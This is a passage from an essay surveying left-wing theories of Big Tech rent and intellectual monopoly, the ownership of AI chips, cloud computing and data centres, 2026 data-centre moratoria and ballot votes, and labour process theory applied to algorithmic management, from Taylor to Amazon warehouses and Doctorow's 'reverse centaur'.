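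Rikap (2023), in *Capitalism as Usual?*, argues that large technology companies collect rent by controlling knowledge. Universities, start-ups and volunteer programmers do research with a large company, which has the data, computers and specialists to turn the results into products. The company protects these products with patents and secrecy. It then rents out the software through its cloud without revealing the code, so customers pay to use it and their data improve it, but they learn little about how it works. The company uses the income from its lead to fund the next round of research, and the smaller firms become its contractors. Rikap calls this "intellectual monopoly".

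Rikap's main evidence comes from Microsoft. Between 2012 and 2021, its staff published 15,170 scientific papers, 88% of them written with people from other organisations, but Microsoft shared ownership of only about 1% of its 35,233 patents. Rikap takes this as a measure of how much knowledge the company captures. The gap is suggestive, but she doesn't trace particular patents to particular joint papers, and many patents may come from engineering that Microsoft did alone. Anyone can also read the papers, though the stronger part of her argument is that few others have the equipment to use them.

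The four accounts overlap, but they point to different sources of income, and different evidence would count against each.

| Account | Main source of income | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform capitalism (Srnicek) | Services that data improve, sold in competition with other platforms | Leading platforms stop investing and keep their users anyway |
| Surveillance capitalism (Zuboff) | Predicting and steering behaviour | Income barely falls when a company loses personal data |
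| Technofeudalism (Varoufakis, Durand) | Tolls on a digital space that others must use | Fees fall towards cost as rivals appear |
| Intellectual monopoly (Rikap) | Exclusive control of knowledge that others helped to produce | Firms with modest means catch up by using published research |

In 2021, Apple began requiring apps on its phones to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps, which provided a rough test of Zuboff's account. Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, or roughly 8% of its previous year's revenue. So the data were valuable, but Meta kept most of its income. The test is only partial because Meta could still record everything people did on Facebook and Instagram.

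Google's advertising exchange, AdX, offers some of the best evidence of rent. Judge Brinkema found that Google had kept AdX's commission at 20% for years and that this was above a competitive price. A fee that stays high for that long is hard to explain as a temporary reward for innovation. This doesn't show that most of Google's income is rent, let alone that capitalism has ended.

### The AI boom as a test

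Morozov's main objection to the feudal theory is that these companies invest heavily instead of just collecting rent. Alphabet's research and development spending rose from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent $42.7 billion in 2020 and employed over a million people. He asks why, if they were lazy landlords, they wouldn't fire everyone and stop spending. He thinks Google makes a product, search results, that takes a great deal of capital to produce.

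Morozov also objects to the history that theorists of technofeudalism rely on. They tend to assume that capitalists normally get rich by hiring workers and innovating, so taking things without payment looks like a return to an older system. But Marx connected the rise of capitalism with slavery and the plunder of the Americas. Morozov argues that dispossession never stopped, and that calling it feudal makes ordinary capitalism look better than it is. He admits that he entertained the idea of "digital feudalism" himself around 2016.

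The AI boom has made the objection about investment much stronger. *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (Durand, 2025) reports Morozov's updated case, which is that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and were fighting price wars over AI services. A pure rent collector would have little reason to do either. The boom has also made some of the older evidence for stagnation out of date. Rikap complained that Microsoft's cash and short-term investments equalled 95% of its revenue in 2020, but by mid-2025 the figure was about a third.

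Durand replies that feudal lords also spent heavily, on fortifications, wars and lavish parties. Rikap had already described the intellectual monopolist as a "proactive rentier", which must keep investing or lose its lead. Suppose a company collects $40 billion a year in rent and expects a rival's AI to take half of it. It could sensibly spend up to $20 billion a year to prevent that, even if its own AI brought in no new customers. High investment alone therefore doesn't show whether a company is a capitalist producer or a rentier protecting its income.

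This reply is good, but it creates a problem for the feudal theory. If several companies each spend most of their rent on defending it, their shareholders may end up with little more than an ordinary return. The more of the AI boom Durand explains as defensive spending, the less rent is left for the companies' owners. Rikap's version fits this better than Varoufakis's because she expects the monopolist to keep working for its position.

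According to evidence in the search case, Google paid $26.3 billion for default placement in 2021, not far below Alphabet's research budget of about $32 billion. Those payments gave nobody a better search engine and served almost entirely to protect Google's position. A data centre may also protect that position, but it does computing that someone wants. If rivals' data centres drive the price of that computing down towards its cost, the spending will look like ordinary capitalist competition. If a few owners can keep the price high for years after construction slows, Durand and Rikap will have a better case.

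Durand prefers to judge by the whole economy. He points out that net private investment in the euro area, Britain and the United States fell sharply after 2008 and had not recovered by 2024. He dates the slowdown in productivity to the mid-1990s. Digital tolls can hardly have started that slowdown, since Google didn't exist yet. His figures also stop before much of the AI spending. He acknowledges that finance, inequality and government policy also matter, but his figures don't separate their effects from those of the tolls.

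### What the choice of theory changes

If Zuboff is right, a strict privacy law would do the companies the most damage. Srnicek borrows her comparison between asking these firms for privacy and asking Henry Ford to build each Model T by hand. Both writers treat intrusion as part of the business, so voluntary promises of privacy are unlikely to last. Morozov worries that Google could satisfy Zuboff by dropping advertising and charging for searches, while still using other people's web pages without paying for them. If he is right about where the profit comes from, a law that made Google pay publishers could hurt it more than a law that limited tracking.

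Antitrust works best on rents that depend on keeping competitors out of a market, as AdX's commission did. Durand and Rikap say in Social Europe that Big Tech is a challenge that "antitrust tools can't tame". Rikap complains that a US congressional investigation of technology giants left out Microsoft, although 77% of the world's desktop computers ran Windows. Separating Windows from Microsoft's cloud business would still leave each resulting company with its own patents and secret code. On her account, compulsory licensing, or conditions on publicly funded research, would address the source of the power more directly.

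A tax on pure rent is unusually attractive because the waterfall keeps flowing whatever its owner pays. If the government took half of the marketplace's $20, the company would still earn $13 on each lamp, far more than the $3 it needs to stay in business. But if the $20 rewards a risky investment, the same tax could discourage the next one. Rikap's proactive rentier is hard to tax well because its income is partly rent and partly the budget for new research. A tax that let companies deduct investment in full would discourage investment less than a tax on revenue.

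The theory also affects who the left sees as allies. If technology companies are feudal lords, then manufacturers who pay them tolls could join workers and users against them. The philosopher Frédéric Lordon fears that such an alliance would replace a break with capitalism, according to the introduction to Durand's 2025 reply. The argument also matters outside academia. Historical Materialism, a Marxist journal, quotes a description of Durand as a key intellectual reference for the movement around La France insoumise, the French left-wing party.

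Public ownership also raises the problem of who controls the state. In *How Big Tech Became Part of the State*, Morozov and Durand (2025) discuss whether the technology billionaires at Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration had captured political power or had come to submit to it. Durand fears that governments are losing the ability to act without these companies. Morozov stresses how much the companies owe to American military and intelligence spending, which suggests that Washington has more leverage than the feudal comparison implies.

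Even a willing state would need to know what it was buying. A public owner of Google Search could stop charging advertisers, just as a public owner of the waterfall could stop charging the miller, but it would then need another way to pay the engineers.

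## Who controls chips, cloud computing and data centres

A public owner of AI would have to decide which part of it to buy. ChatGPT is an application. Its answers come from a model, which runs on specialised chips in a data centre. Different companies lead at each of these four layers. Many left critics now think the chips and data centres matter most, because anyone who offers a model or an application has to pay for computing whether or not they make money from it.

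### From chips to applications

Chips have the fewest suppliers. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do the multiplications needed to train and run a model, and Nvidia designs most GPUs. *AI interregnum*, Čerkez's review of Nick Srnicek's latest book, puts Nvidia's share of the GPU market at up to 92%. That figure slightly overstates Nvidia's hold on AI chips, since Google and Amazon design their own, which aren't GPUs. Nvidia relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture its chips, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

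Cloud companies fill data centres with chips and rent out the computing power. Srnicek says Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about 64% of the world market, while The Nation says they hold more than two-thirds. Both figures cover all kinds of cloud computing. In a report, the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group, accuses the three companies of charging customers different prices for the same service and making it needlessly hard to switch.

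The market for AI models looks more competitive. Srnicek counts as many as 96 organisations that released a model in 2023. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the strongest public models, and Chinese developers are some months behind. Applications are the most crowded layer because a small firm can build one on another company's model.

### How developers become tied to cloud companies

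The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* explains how cloud providers gained power over AI developers. OpenAI needed more computing than it could afford. Microsoft supplied it cheaply, and in return OpenAI agreed to spend billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud and to give Microsoft a share of its future revenue, which was 20% by early 2025. Anthropic made deals with Amazon and Google, and the French developer Mistral made one with Microsoft.

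Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which promises to spend the money on the cloud company's computing. Providing that computing costs the cloud company $6 billion. It reports $10 billion of extra sales and has in effect paid $6 billion for shares priced at $10 billion. If the developer fails, the cloud company still has its data centres. The bargain is worse when chips are scarce, because the cloud company could then have sold the same computing to someone else for $10 billion in cash.

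Srnicek describes another route, which he calls "control without ownership". A large company hires a start-up's staff without buying the start-up, and so can avoid a merger review. Microsoft did this in 2024 with Inflection, whose former chief executive now runs Microsoft AI. Britain's competition authority nevertheless decided that the hiring amounted to a merger, which it then cleared.

Cloud companies and AI developers depend on each other, however. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Within a week OpenAI also signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. A developer that several cloud companies want as a customer can bargain over price, but it still needs at least one of them. Smaller cloud companies also depend on larger ones. When CoreWeave, a specialist in AI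 computing, sold shares to the public in 2025, its filings showed that it relied heavily on Microsoft, one of the companies it was supposed to compete with.

### "Silicon Empires" and the alliance with the state

*Silicon Empires* (Srnicek, 2025) identifies four strategies for capturing the value that AI creates. Amazon follows an infrastructure strategy, collecting rent on data centres from as many users as possible, whichever model they use. OpenAI's frontier strategy is to build the most capable general model and let customers adapt it. Google has a conglomerate strategy, which Public Seminar describes as providing AI tools adapted to particular industries. Meta chose an open strategy and gave its Llama models away. This limited what rivals could charge, and Meta could afford it because its money came from advertising.

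Companies mix these strategies, but distinguishing them helps show which companies are at risk. OpenAI has to keep outspending its rivals while renting much of its computing from companies that also sell AI. Amazon gets paid even if a customer picks the wrong model. Meta will release its models openly only as long as it suits the company, and Mark Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

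In the second half of the book, Srnicek argues that large technology companies used to favour free trade and the free movement of data, a position he calls the "Silicon Valley consensus". AI changed what they needed, because data centres require land, water, minerals and a great deal of electricity. A friendly government can secure supplies, grant tax breaks and override local opposition. Tan, a researcher at MIT, similarly describes a "techno-nationalist alliance" between industry leaders and the state.

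The change is clearest in military work. According to Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs*, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military uses of their AI at the start of 2024 but had changed course within a year. Smaller firms such as Palantir and Anduril depend more directly on government contracts. Anduril took over Microsoft's $22 billion augmented-reality programme for soldiers. Srnicek distinguishes this group, the "new tech right", from the more orthodox free-marketeers who run the biggest companies.

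Srnicek uses the same division to explain why American policy on chips keeps changing. Nvidia wants to sell to China, while start-ups like OpenAI want to limit foreign access to advanced hardware. The second Trump administration first banned exports of Nvidia's H20 chip and then allowed them. China has concentrated on spreading AI through its industries, partly because it can't get enough advanced chips to compete at the frontier. Srnicek thinks this approach may serve China better in the long run than America's pursuit of the best model.

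The account is persuasive about chips but less so about motives. Barbrook and Cameron pointed out that the industry relied on the state even in its free-market period. Commercial interest also doesn't easily explain Anthropic's dispute with the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in 2026. In *Missing from the Future*, the political theorist Jodi Dean writes that Anthropic resisted the use of its AI for domestic surveillance and in unsupervised weapons, and that the government labelled it a "supply chain risk". A company that only wanted state contracts would have given way. The episode supports Morozov's view that Washington still has considerable power over these firms.

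### "Artificial Power" and the test of open models

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the industry's power, made a more combative case in *Artificial Power* (2025). The report argues that campaigners should ask whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power", tied to Microsoft's, is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. It also calls AI a bubble with no profitable uses "even on the horizon". That claim looks much weaker now that businesses pay heavily for AI that writes code, although the developers' revenue is not the same as profit.

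The report's better argument is that cloud companies gain however the technology develops. They control the supply if computing stays scarce, and if models become more efficient, their costs fall and people use AI more. The gain from efficiency is not guaranteed, however. If the computing needed for each answer falls by 90%, people must request more than ten times as many answers for total computing use to rise. If they request only five times as many, it halves, and companies that have just built data centres are left with chips that lose value every year. Jacobin's reviewer, Ben Wray, makes the more modest and believable claim that even a crash is unlikely to bring down the largest firms.

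Open-weight models test both accounts. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download and run a model without paying them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released one comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the computing cost. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% in a day, but those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Investors apparently thought, as the AI Now Institute did, that cheap models would help companies that already had the customers.

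Europe and the United States have since produced large open models too. Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, in October 2026, according to The Next Web. Amazon released Ergo in December. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. It also reported that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. Developers of closed models can still charge for better performance, but they can't charge much for work that a free model does well enough, so lasting rent from models looks doubtful.

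Running a large open model still takes expensive equipment. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory just to store its parameters. Nvidia's H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so the model needs at least eight of them. Most firms and public bodies will rent this equipment rather than buy it. Open weights let them move the same model to a different cloud company, which puts some pressure on prices, but nearly all the alternatives also buy from Nvidia. Ergo is an example of Srnicek's infrastructure strategy, since Amazon can give away a model and sell the computing to run it.

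### What data centres cost their neighbours

Owners of computing infrastructure are hard to compete with, but they need a site, a power connection and usually someone's permission. Local campaigns have used these needs as leverage. NY Renews (2026), a New York climate coalition, says that data centres use huge amounts of fresh water, pollute the air, threaten jobs and raise electricity bills. The evidence for these claims varies widely in strength.

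Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimated that data centres used 4.4% of America's electricity in 2023. The International Energy Agency puts worldwide use at about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and expects it to reach roughly 1,000 by 2030.

The strongest evidence on electricity bills comes from PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people between New Jersey and Illinois. PJM pays power stations in advance to be available when demand peaks. Its independent monitor calculated that data centres, including some not yet built, added $9.3 billion to these payments for the year from June 2025. That is about $140 a person, although businesses pay part of it.

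But new demand can make electricity cheaper. Suppose a network costs $100 million a year and its customers use a billion kilowatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour carries 10 cents of network costs. A data centre that uses another 250 million kilowatt-hours on the existing lines cuts this to 8 cents. If it needs new lines costing $50 million a year and all customers share the expense, the figure rises to 12 cents. Researchers at Berkeley and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where demand had grown most since 2019 tended to have smaller price rises. PJM's experience suggests that this stops being true when demand grows faster than anyone can build power stations.

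Charging data centres for their own power lines would deal with part of the problem. New Jersey passed a law in July 2026 that sets separate electricity rates for them, according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026). But separate rates can't do much about PJM's shared market, where a shortage raises the price for everybody.

Water is a smaller problem nationally than campaigners often suggest. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023, less than the country's public water systems supply in half a day. The power stations that supply their electricity consumed about twelve times as much. Data centres can still use a large share of the water in a small town. Google's took 29% of the water used in The Dalles, Oregon, in 2021. Companies can cool data centres with less water, but this often takes more electricity.

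Gianluca Guidi and colleagues estimated in 2024 that American data centres were responsible for about 105 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 2% of the national total. Local air pollution is a particular worry where companies burn gas on site. Musk's xAI brought dozens of gas turbines to Memphis, Tennessee, before it had permits for any of them. City-commissioned air tests in 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but didn't measure ozone, one of the residents' main concerns. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, traces much of the national movement against data centres to the Black-led groups that fought xAI in Memphis.

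Noise is the least well measured effect of data centres. Fans and generators can produce a constant low hum, but local limits usually rely on a decibel scale that gives low frequencies little weight, so a company can comply with them and still keep people awake. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that 29% of the state's data centres stood within 200 feet of land zoned for housing.

### Sanders's pause and the state bills

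In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a nationwide moratorium on building AI data centres in the United States. Sanders said the country could not let "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" decide its future (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would pause construction and upgrades at any site used to develop or run AI "at scale", and at sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI. A site drawing 20 megawatts constantly uses about as much electricity as 16,000 American homes. Work could resume only after Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended the pause. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release,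 prevent job losses from AI and share the companies' wealth with the public. They would also have to ensure that new data centres did not raise anyone's bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and that affected communities could refuse them.

Nobody has worked out how to meet some of these conditions, so the pause could last a very long time. To keep construction from moving abroad, the bill would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. It would also make the government publish quarterly figures on each site's water, emissions and noise, which would be useful even without a pause. The House version had nine Democratic co-sponsors in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) carried an Associated Press report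 that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

Maine's legislature voted in April 2026 to ban data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill. She called a moratorium "appropriate" but wanted an exemption for a project with strong local support at a former mill in the town of Jay (Maine Governor's Office, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*). The bill's sponsor answered that protecting one project put all ratepayers at risk (Bloomberg Government, *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*). The House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, about 20 votes short of the two-thirds it needed (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*). Maine did end tax incentives for data centres and set up an advisory council.

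New York then became the first state with a moratorium. Its legislature passed a one-year pause in June, and *Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026) gives the threshold as 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower order in July. According to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center*, it stops state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for a year. By then, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres, more than a third of the state's usual peak demand, though they often apply for more sites than they build. The legislature's bill was still unsigned after the November election, according to NY Renews' *Gov Hochul* (2026).

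A pause on building new data centres, without price controls or a tax, could increase the rents that left-wing critics of concentrated ownership want to reduce. If nobody can build, existing data centres become scarcer, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which own the most, can charge more for theirs.

### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November, voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures on whether to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney reports that 77% of voters rejected data-centre development. Ten cities and villages in Ohio changed their charters to restrict large data centres, several with more than 70% of the vote, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026).

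The issue was already contentious in these places, and citizens rather than officials had started more than half the measures, so 77% is not an estimate of national opinion. Still, losing almost everywhere is a bad result for an industry whose supporters had spent millions of dollars on the elections. Ruddock notes that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine both support a pause. Democrats also won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which sets electricity rates and may therefore affect household bills more than any of the local bans.

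Some conservatives also want to restrict data centres. *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wants limits on them. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control among voters' concerns, and conservatives can share both.

### Building work, tax revenue and Dean's objection

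Building-trades unions have an immediate reason to disagree with Sanders. Virginia's auditors found that a typical large data centre employs about 1,500 people at the height of construction, and Goldman Sachs estimates that such work has added 319,000 jobs above trend nationally. Sanders's bill would require prevailing wages, apprenticeships and union agreements on later projects, but these wouldn't replace the wages an electrician loses during the pause. The unions' case is much weaker once the building is finished, because the site then employs about 50 people. Unions that depend on construction therefore need a continuing supply of new sites, each of which a town has to live with for decades.

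Tax revenue is a better argument for data centres in some places than in others. In the five Virginia localities where the industry was best established, it supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue. For the county at 31%, refusing data centres would mean higher taxes on homes or fewer teachers. But the state had given up $928 million in sales tax on data-centre equipment in a single year, so a county can gain from a deal that costs the rest of the state money. In Texas, the campaign group Good Jobs First projects that a similar exemption will cost nearly $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters connected such tax breaks with their schools closing.

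Jodi Dean, a communist, objects that local data-centre campaigns ask for too little. She calls these struggles "meaningful", but says they rely on environmental and cost-of-living arguments while "feuding tech lords" and their backers decide how AI develops. A town that wins lower bills and quieter cooling fans gains no say over what the models do, and the developer can try another town. She lists the left's options as ignoring, refusing, adapting to, embracing, regulating or seizing AI, and admits that seizing it depends on a revolution that is unlikely soon.

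The AI Now Institute is more hopeful and sees the data-centre fights as "fertile ground" for a wider movement. This is plausible, because people who have organised against a power line already have meetings, leaders and a grievance against a large company. But the industry could most easily settle that grievance by paying for the power line. Sanders tries to use the local anger for larger purposes in his bill, which even cites a call by scientists to prohibit superintelligence. The bill's conditions on wealth and jobs address Dean's complaint more directly than any town's zoning rules, though who would own the models or decide what they are for is left to later laws.

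## How employers use technology to direct and cheapen work

For now, employers decide what AI is used for in most workplaces. Marxists have a detailed theory of how employers make such choices, called labour process theory. It covers how employers divide, direct and supervise work, and who holds the knowledge needed to do it. Marxists use it to argue that owners choose machines partly to control workers.

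### Buying time and buying skill

A firm that hires a machinist for eight hours buys his capacity to work, but it can't be sure how much work it will get, because his output depends on his effort and his knowledge of metal. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Braverman (1974) takes this distinction between the capacity to work and the work done from Marx, and bases a history of management on it. He says early capitalists tried to avoid the problem by paying people a fixed price for nails or cloth made at home, but they couldn't reorganise work they didn't supervise, so they gathered workers under one roof and began to manage them.

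Control can also make labour cheaper. The English mathematician Charles Babbage pointed out in 1832 that an employer who divides up a job can pay for skill only where the job needs it. Suppose a repair takes ten hours, of which two need a mechanic who earns $40 an hour. Someone with a week's training could do the rest for $20 an hour. The repair costs $400 if the mechanic does all of it and $240 if the employer splits the work. The employer saves $160 without anyone working faster, but the mechanic loses eight hours' work and the new employee doesn't learn the trade.

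A manager who wants to divide a job like this has to know how to do it. Frederick Taylor, an American engineer, admitted that when he was a foreman at Midvale Steel his workers knew ten times as much as he did. Over 26 years he ran between 30,000 and 50,000 metal-cutting experiments, and he turned the results into a slide rule that gave machinists the best settings. Braverman finds three principles in Taylor's writings: managers should collect the knowledge that workers have built up, move all the planning into a separate office, and give each worker exact instructions with a time limit. He considers the second principle the decisive one, and calls it the separation of "conception from execution".

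Taylor's favourite example was a labourer he called Schmidt, who loaded iron at Bethlehem Steel. A man with a watch told Schmidt when to walk and when to rest. His daily load rose from 12.5 tons to 47.5 and his pay from $1.15 to $1.85, so the labour cost of loading a ton fell from about 9 cents to 4. By Taylor's own account, only one man in eight could keep this up. The historians Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni showed in 1974 that Taylor had embellished much of the story, so it is more reliable as evidence of his aims than as a record of events.

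Machines can replace some of the instructions, since an assembly line sets the pace by moving. Braverman thought machines could be used differently, with a small group of workers who had engineering knowledge running an automated factory and sharing out the dull jobs. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) notes that critics have accused him of romanticising craft work. He had anticipated this criticism in his introduction, writing that he felt "nostalgia for an age that has not yet come into being".

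### The machine tool that recorded a machinist

*Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), a history first published in 1984, examines a case where engineers could automate the same work in two ways. In early 1946, about 15,000 workers at General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, joined a national strike and won a rise of 18.5 cents an hour. The next year, GE engineers there demonstrated a system called record-playback. A skilled machinist made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. The machine could then repeat them from the tape to within a thousandth of an inch.

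The rival method, numerical control, came from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project funded by the US Air Force. A programmer in an office worked out every movement from the drawing and wrote it as numbers. Both methods promised to reduce the need for skilled machinists, but record-playback still needed one each time the shop made a new part. Earl Troup, a GE engineer, told Noble that numerical control brought "a shift of control to management" and asked, "why shouldn't we have control over it?"

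This is unusually direct evidence of motive, but it doesn't prove that control was the deciding factor. Noble also reports that record-playback copied any errors in the template, used about 200 electronic tubes and attracted almost no buyers. The Air Force wanted shapes that no machinist could cut by hand. GE's engineers thought they could fix many of the faults with more time and money, but they got neither. A company that cared only about cost and its largest customer might well have made the same choice.

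Numerical control also affected workers differently in different workplaces. In a published exchange, Kuttner and Fallows both objected to the idea that it generally deskilled workers. Kuttner, who ran a machine-tool company in Michigan and had an interest in the matter, said that aerospace firms of the kind Noble studied had fewer than 10% of the installed machines and that most were in small workshops, where he thought they increased workers' skill. Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired its history but thought Noble had overstated the threat from automation in general. The technology made it easier for employers to take planning away from machinists, but a small workshop often had nobody else to do it.

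### Warehouse targets and injuries

Algorithmic management is software that assigns, times, rates, pays or disciplines workers. In an Amazon warehouse, a scanner records when a worker handles each item, so the company can measure the seconds between items. This lets Amazon time everyone at once, whereas Taylor needed an observer with a watch for each worker. Software compares the worker's rate with a target and logs long gaps as "time off task". According to documents that The Verge obtained in 2019, Amazon dismissed about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in roughly a year. The system could generate warnings and dismissals by itself, although Amazon said supervisors could override them.

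Project Elderwand, an internal Amazon study in 2021, examined how this pace affected workers' bodies. It estimated that someone picking items from shelves could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, or 194 an hour, before the risk of a lower-back injury rose. A worker making 250 an hour would reach that limit in less than eight hours. According to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, the company never made rules to keep workers under the limit, because of the possible effect on "customer experience".

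An earlier study, Project Soteria, examined the effects of Amazon's decisions during the pandemic to give workers more time off and stop disciplining them for being slow. The researchers found that both changes lowered the risk of injury and asked Amazon to keep them, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. Executives refused, citing productivity. The Senate HELP Committee, which Bernie Sanders then chaired, says the executives redirected the project towards getting as much output as possible without increasing injuries.

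Amazon calls the Soteria paper "analytically unsound". Common Dreams reports that a second internal team suggested that injuries came from workers' "frailty". A before-and-after comparison is difficult during a pandemic because so much else about the work changed, but Elderwand's estimate doesn't depend on that comparison. Amazon also recorded 30% more injuries than the warehousing average in 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Fosters Unsafe Warehouses, Sanders Investigation Finds* (2024). The company told Quartz that the Senate report was "wrong on the facts" and relied on outdated documents. It prefers to compare itself with similar employers. That comparison may be fairer, but it doesn't explain why Amazon didn't enforce its own researchers' limit.

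### Pay on the road and monitoring in the office

Ride-hailing drivers have no foreman and can stop work at any time. The company directs them mainly through the pay its app offers for each trip. The legal scholar Veena Dubal argued in 2023 that this allows "algorithmic wage discrimination", in which drivers doing similar work for similar hours earn different and unpredictable amounts.

Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford tested part of this in 2025 using records of 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers. After Uber introduced "dynamic pricing", under which its share of the fare varies from trip to trip, drivers' average hourly pay before costs fell from just over £22 to just over £19. Uber's median share rose from 25% to 29%, an extra 80p on a £20 fare. Drivers also spent longer waiting for work.

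Uber disputed the findings. The drivers were volunteers, and the researchers had no comparison group that kept the old system, so an influx of new drivers might explain some of the fall. The study also couldn't establish Dubal's most serious charge, that a platform may use a driver's history to find the lowest offer he will accept.

Drivers value the freedom to choose their hours. M. Keith Chen and colleagues, one of whom worked for Uber, estimated in 2019 that drivers gained more than twice as much from the arrangement as they would from less flexible work. Labour process theorists can accept this. Qin and Cheon (2026), in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, describe how Michael Burawoy found factory workers competing to beat their piece-rate quotas. The workers enjoyed the game, and the company got its output with little open pressure from managers. Bonuses for completing a set number of trips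 can work the same way.

Employers use software to measure office workers' keystrokes, mouse movements and time spent in each program. The New York Times reported in 2022 that eight of the ten largest private employers in the United States tracked individual workers' productivity. At UnitedHealth, a health insurer, social workers lost credit for time spent counselling patients, a central part of their job, because they weren't typing.

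Monitoring doesn't seem to raise output much, either. In a 2022 analysis, Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples of workers and found no average improvement in performance and slightly more stress. This fits poorly with the theory that employers seek control because it is profitable. Some managers may be wrong about what monitoring achieves, or may value it for other reasons, such as making remote workers easier to discipline.

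### Doctorow's reverse centaur

In automation research, a "centaur" is a person assisted by a machine, such as someone driving a car. Cory Doctorow uses "reverse centaur" for a person who has to assist a machine. In his December 2025 lecture on Pluralistic, *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI*, his example is an Amazon delivery driver. Cameras track the driver's eyes and mouth, and software reports missed quotas. The company needs the driver only because the van can't yet drive itself or carry a parcel to the door.

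Taylor's planners took over decisions from workers and, in principle, responsibility for those decisions too. In Doctorow's account of AI, software takes over the decisions but workers still take the blame. He imagines a salesman who tells a hospital to fire nine-tenths of its radiologists, saving $20 million a year, and pay half the savings to an AI company. The remaining radiologists approve the software's diagnoses at great speed, and if it misses a tumour, the hospital blames the radiologist who signed off. Doctorow calls this an "accountability sink", a term he borrows from Dan Davies. Another Pluralistic post gives a real example, a freelance writer who had to produce a whole summer supplement of reading lists. Doctorow thinks nobody could have done this without AI, and that the writer's real job was to take the blame for its mistakes.

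People find it hard to catch a machine's errors. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%. A hospital that relies on a doctor's sign-off to prevent AI mistakes is probably expecting too much of it.

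But a hospital can use similar software without turning its radiologists into reverse centaurs. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, AI helped decide whether each mammogram needed one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas. In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and detected 29% more cancers, without a significant increase in false alarms. Doctorow says he would welcome AI as a second opinion but expects that to cost more, whereas in Sweden it reduced the labour needed. Managers decide who gains from such improvements, as they do in Schneier and Sanders's example of the doctor.

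Doctorow similarly says that experienced programmers who choose when to use AI often enjoy it, but he expects employers to make the rest review AI-written code. One danger is that a model invents a plausible name for a code library, and an attacker then publishes a malicious library under that name. Newer coding tools catch many invented names by running the code, but this doesn't help if the attacker's library runs without errors. The reviewer then has to notice it in whatever time the employer allows.

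### The people who label the data

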